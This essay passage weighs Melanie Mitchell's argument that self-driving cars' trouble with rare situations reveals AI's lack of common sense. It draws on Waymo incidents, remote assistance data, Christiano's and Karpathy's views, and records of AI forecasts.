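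In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which caused minor injuries. Waymo said its simulation suggested that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation. This situation isn't rare either, since Waymo's safety page lists pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars among the things its fleet meets regularly. The car seems to have reacted well, but a careful driver might have been driving more slowly beside a school, and that kind of judgment is closer to what Mitchell means by common sense.

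Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in 2026 after some entered closed construction zones on motorways. Defant counts 13 incidents, none of which caused a crash or an injury. Any one layout of cones may be new, but roadworks are among the most predictable obstacles on a motorway. They are both an ordinary case and part of the long tail, like Koopman's examples of familiar objects in new combinations.

Floods are better candidates for the long tail. A Claims Journal headline said Waymo had suspended its Atlanta service because its cars couldn't handle flooded streets. A driver may go years without encountering a flooded street, but a fleet across the southern United States will encounter some every year. People also drive into floodwater, so misjudging its depth isn't a mistake unique to self-driving cars.

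When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. A single dark signal is a minor problem, because the rule is simply to treat the junction as an all-way stop. But hundreds failed at once, and Koopman argues that companies need enough remote staff to cope when that happens.

These cases are a biased sample. Regulators act on patterns, so a single failure in a situation that won't recur is unlikely to lead to a recall. Remote staff also resolve many odd situations before they become news. Even so, the school bus cases weaken both the skeptics' claim that rare situations are what holds the cars back and the optimists' assumption that a company with enough data will at least get the common situations right.

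### Remote assistance

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that the remote agents who respond to its cars' requests for help give advice but don't steer, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Futurism reported that the software can reject this advice. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though Waymo said in the letter that this had happened only in training. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for the whole fleet, roughly half of them in the Philippines.

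Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California's data for the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles or so. If the rate was similar across the fleet in February, each agent on duty dealt with fewer than two stops an hour, which fits Waymo's account that the agents answer occasional questions and don't drive the cars.

The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. A fleet that was steadily learning to handle rare situations should need less help over time, but two quarters are too few to show a trend, and Waymo may have started driving on harder streets or set its cars to request help more readily. The count also doesn't distinguish a car that might have hit someone from one that was stuck behind a delivery van.

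Koopman thinks that safety in rare situations depends on these agents. He describes a robotaxi service as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and says that by relying on remote staff the industry "has already admitted defeat" on covering every edge case with training. For the hybrid to be safe, the car must detect when it needs help, and the agent must understand the scene, including what happened before the call, and have enough time and control to resolve the problem. Agents must also rarely be wrong, because a car that requests help with something like whether a light is red can't check the answer.

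The Cruise crash shows why he starts with the car. The car moved off without recognising that a person was underneath, so remote staff had no chance to stop it. Remote agents can also make things worse. *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (techyes, 2026) lists an Austin Waymo that drove past a school bus among the incidents related to remote agents. Outsiders can't tell how common such errors are. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies, complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and found that safety practices varied widely.

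Koopman is surely right that the service needs these people. If cars got stuck every 200 miles and nobody helped them, they would soon block the streets. His stronger claim, that these people prevent serious crashes, is plausible but hard to test while companies don't publish the cars' requests for help or how often the answers matter. Either way, Waymo's crash statistics measure the cars and the staff together.

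### Whether driving needs common sense

Mitchell's third premise is that handling the long tail takes common sense, which machines lack. This could mean that companies can't deploy driverless cars widely until the cars have something like human common sense. Waymo's service is strong evidence against that claim. Thousands of its cars drive millions of miles a week in ordinary city traffic, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause or suffer, and few people would say the cars understand the world as a person does.

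A defender of Mitchell could answer that the service does use human common sense, which remote agents supply every 200 miles. That is a fair point, and it would be a strong one if each car needed its own full-time agent. But there is one agent for about 40 cars, and needing that little human judgement hasn't prevented the service from growing. The defender could also say that 3,800 cars in 14 cities isn't wide deployment in a country with hundreds of millions of vehicles, though that argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

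The premise could instead mean that a car needs common sense to drive anywhere a human can. Waymo's record is much weaker evidence against this claim, because the company chooses and maps its streets, suspends service when its cars can't handle flooding, and has not yet published results for snow or motorways. Most people can drive in an unfamiliar town in bad weather without calling anyone for help. No company has a Level 5 car in service, so nobody has tested the claim.

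Mitchell's claim that fully autonomous cars would not be widely deployed soon fits the reading about deployment better, since "wide deployment" refers to how many cars are on the road, not whether one car can go everywhere. However, "fully autonomous" could mean Level 5, which is how many people understood the Musk promise she quotes in 2021. If a car that carries paying passengers across San Francisco with no one in the driver's seat counts as fully autonomous, then her 2019 prediction was too pessimistic about what engineers could achieve without solving common sense. As a claim about Level 5, it could still turn out to be right.

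## Whether the lesson of driving carries over to AI in general

Mitchell's fourth premise is that the lack of common sense that limits self-driving cars also keeps present AI from becoming general AI. This premise needs evidence from outside driving, as does the shorter argument that people who misjudged self-driving cars have probably misjudged AI as well.

### A lost bet on ten cities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, gave the most detailed reply to the shorter argument, though he had misjudged cars himself. In early 2016 he bet that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made the bet about a dozen times at even odds, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. He lost because only Phoenix clearly counted by the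 deadline.

Writing that month, Christiano denied that experts had been wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he had asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He traced the optimism to Musk, to headlines too vague to count as forecasts, and to company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify. That fits Mitchell's list, which includes no AI researcher. But his own sample isn't much better, because someone looking for people to bet against will mostly meet sceptics. Several carmakers did name 2020 as their target.

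Christiano also questioned whether driving is an easy problem that AI should solve long before it can do engineering or science. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could be just as hard for a machine as those jobs, or harder. This is Moravec's paradox, which Mitchell relies on too, but here it counts against her conclusion. Delays in self-driving cars would suggest an even longer wait for AI that can do science if driving were the easier problem, but they are weak evidence if nobody knows which is easier.

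Christiano thought the need for reliability would hold AI back less in most other work than in driving. Most minutes of driving are easy, but a driver must not fail in the rare dangerous ones, when there is no time to check. A software engineer can write tests and fix a mistake before anyone depends on the code. Christiano conceded one general lesson, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than results on academic tests suggest. He expected to see that gap throughout machine learning.

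With hindsight, he thought the evidence available in 2016 justified a chance of 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. His new median forecast for public robotaxis in ten of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years away, or about January 2026. Waymo passed ten cities in the first half of 2026, so he was wrong by a few months, or slightly more if some of those cities are too small to count. For a stricter version, with cars able to handle more than half the commutes within each city, his median was January 2027.

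Christiano gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with economic effects as large as those of cheap simulated human experts. That is roughly the chance he thought he should have given the ten cities. He argued that the cases differ because people working on cars thought 30% was too high, while the AI researchers he most respects thought it was too low. Relying much on this difference is risky, because he chose whose opinion counted and because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

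### How far one miss should move a reader

Suppose a reader doesn't know whether a forecaster is calibrated or overoptimistic. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 60% chance, 40% of them fail to happen. Suppose that for an overoptimistic forecaster, 80% fail. One miss then multiplies the odds that the forecaster is overoptimistic by

0.8 / 0.4 = 2

The miss should double the odds a reader gives to overoptimism. A reader who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 33%, or 1 to 2, and one who started at 50% should move to 67%. If the event had happened, the odds would have fallen to a third of their starting value (0.2 / 0.6), so a success would have been stronger evidence against overoptimism than the miss was for it.

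The effect on a forecast of transformative AI is smaller. The overoptimistic forecaster says 60% when the true chance is 20%, which overstates the odds by a factor of six. If he exaggerates equally about AI, his 30% forecast for transformative AI by 2033 should be about 7%. The reader who began with a 20% suspicion that the forecaster was overoptimistic would have put the chance at about 25% before the missed driving forecast and 22% after it. For the reader who began at 50%, the figure falls from 18% to 14%. Both calculations assume that the forecaster's optimism about cars carries over fully to AI. If it carries over only partly, the change is smaller.

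Christiano's dozen bets count as one miss because they were all about the same event. Musk has missed at least nine deadlines. If each miss independently doubled the odds that he is overoptimistic, nine would multiply them by 512. But he was describing the same unfinished system each time, so one underlying mistake could explain most of the misses. Even the full factor of 512 would make it nearly certain only that Musk is overoptimistic. It would count against other forecasters only if they relied on his word or had similar reasons to exaggerate, as the head of a company selling AI might.

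### The case for a general lesson

Some people who know the technology well draw pessimistic conclusions from driving. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. As evidence of good judgement, Allyn-Feuer cites his own 2016 prediction that the long tail would keep Level 4 cars from being commercialised, or nearly commercialised, by 2021. He counts this as correct, although Waymo was carrying passengers around Phoenix without a driver in 2020. The two also define transformative AI very strictly, since cars that safely automated every driving job wouldn't qualify.

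Their 0.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded. They give a 60% chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms and a 40% chance that AI learns faster than people do. The lowest probability, 16%, is that running the equivalent of one human worker costs less than $25 an hour. The remaining steps cover robots, the supply of chips and power, and possible disruptions such as war and regulation. Treating the algorithms and the fast learning as certain would raise the result to only about 1.7%. The estimate therefore depends much more on costs, factories and politics than on Mitchell's points about common sense.

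Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, draws a more direct lesson. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast interview, why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was "not even near done". After a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, he had thought the technology was very close. He now calls what followed a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% to 99% reliability, then from 99% to 99.9%, and so on, takes the same amount of work.

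Karpathy estimated that his team got through two or three nines in five years. At that pace, five more nines would take roughly 8 to 12 years, but one more would take only about two. How well the lesson carries over to another job therefore depends on how many nines that job needs. These figures assume that each nine takes the same amount of work, which is fairly hopeful. In the earlier example where the rates of rare situations fall as i^(−2), each further nine takes a hundred times as much driving.

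He thinks serious software needs many nines of reliability too, because one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. That is a fair answer to Christiano, though engineers can catch many software mistakes before release, which they can't do with the mistakes a car makes on the road. Patel raised another difference. Much of the time spent on self-driving went into reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, and today's large models may provide both from the start. Moving AI into a new occupation could then be more like expanding a robotaxi service to a new city.

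Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models provide without extra work, since they still make many mistakes. He conceded that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. He uses "done" to mean self-driving at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence, so Waymo's growth in 2026 doesn't prove him wrong. He also suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers realise, but said he was guessing about Waymo.

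### Cars, housework and conversation since 2021

Mitchell wrote in the abstract of her 2021 paper that technologies such as self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had turned out to be much harder to develop than many people expected. Robotaxis now serve 14 US cities, but no company has a Level 5 car in service. Housekeeping robots seem to be the furthest behind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that basic physical tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort, though that assessment is now three years old.

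Of the three technologies, conversational AI has changed the most. A book extract in Fortune (2026) describes how large language models start training with nothing like a dictionary and end up using language well. If a lack of common sense were holding back all three technologies, we would expect them to have advanced at similar rates, but they haven't. Either conversation needs less common sense than Mitchell thought, or the models have acquired a fair amount of it.

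Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a language model can write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it, which is a good reason to doubt that the models understand stories as people do. But the example in her abstract still doesn't hold, because a machine that people can talk to at length now exists.

Her 2021 paper also puts conversation among the hardest tasks for machines and complex mathematics among the relatively easier ones. Her view of mathematics has held up very well. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about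 2054. Although Mitchell gave no date, her ranking was a better guide to mathematics than the researchers' forecast, but it was a poor guide to conversation.

AI seems to have advanced fastest where it could learn from a huge record of human behaviour, as in conversation, or where a computer could check its answers, as in mathematics. Housework offers much less of either. Driving is somewhere in between, because developers have plenty of recordings but the worst failures are too rare to provide quick feedback. This explanation is rough, but it accounts for the uneven progress better than a lack of common sense alone does.

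### Forecasts since the paper

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. Researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this result, since critics had accused him of repeating company hype in a 2025 article, but he also reports what he got wrong.

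Other reviews found the opposite error, that forecasters had expected progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, and found that progress was slower than they had predicted. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had counted one hit and four misses among the prominent predictions it had settled. The site tracks "the loudest public predictions", so its tally is a poor guide to what most forecasters thought.

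| Forecast | Outcome | Error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Expected too little | Todd |
| AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Expected too little | Todd |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Expected too little | Todd |
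| Pace of progress in the AI 2027 scenario | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% | Expected too much | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI takes over radiologists' jobs within five years (Geoffrey Hinton, 2016) | A shortage of radiologists in 2026 | Expected too much | Quanta Magazine |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei) | Missed | Expected too much | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman) | Missed | Expected too much | AI Forecast Ledger |

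This record doesn't show that AI forecasters generally promise too much. They have tended to underestimate AI's test results and revenue, though some of the boldest predictions about jobs were premature. The forecast about code also missed its date, but that was a much smaller failure than the missed dates for cars. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about imminent superintelligence, says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers, and he finds it unclear how much their software has improved for users.

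A reader of Christiano's 2023 post drew a similar lesson from driver assistance, predicting that AI would spread as an increasingly capable assistant long before it could fully replace workers. The prediction has been about right for programming so far.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their own tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that organisations will change more slowly, which would delay its effects. One of their examples is self-driving cars, which people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers. This lesson is about how society adopts a technology, and it would hold even if the cars had perfect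 common sense.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check each attempt, and it is hard to use for teaching models to choose a promising research question.

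Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measures the gap between test results and practical work. Extrapolations from benchmarks implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completed inside OpenAI, at the same 80% success rate. For Google, the factor was 41. Some of this gap may reflect messier tasks, but it is the kind of gap that Christiano and Karpathy warned about.

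A factor of 33 is about five doublings. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, so if that trend holds, practical work would be some 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. Even so, a delay of a few years would be much shorter than the time between Karpathy's perfect ride and a robotaxi service in ten cities.

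The gap between checkable and open-ended work is the best current evidence for something like Mitchell's fourth premise, because judging what matters in an unfamiliar situation is part of what she means by common sense. But this evidence comes from research and office work, so it would be just as strong if self-driving cars had arrived on time.

### What Mitchell says now

In the August 2026 Quanta interview, Mitchell uses a different example of a failed forecast, Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists. She says AI can beat doctors on tests of reading scans, but a job is more than a series of separate, well-defined tasks. Unlike her argument about cars, this one doesn't depend on the long tail, and it can hold even if a machine does the task well.

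She is similarly cautious about mathematics. She asks whether AI's success there will spread to other fields or be like the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't necessarily lead to progress elsewhere. She doubts that AI solving every problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős would mean the average person should fear for their job. But she says she would be worried if she were starting out today, and that her son, who is doing a PhD in machine learning, fears that AI will take over the research.

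In the March interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) asked Mitchell whether language models were the best route to human-like intelligence. She replied that they don't yet have the kind of world models, or internal pictures of how things work, that people use to deal with new situations. She is now agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, a softer position than in her 2021 paper. She also said that researchers strongly disagree about timelines, which she takes as a sign of how uncertain things are. She doesn't discuss driving in the Quanta interview, and no public revision of her argument about cars has turned up.
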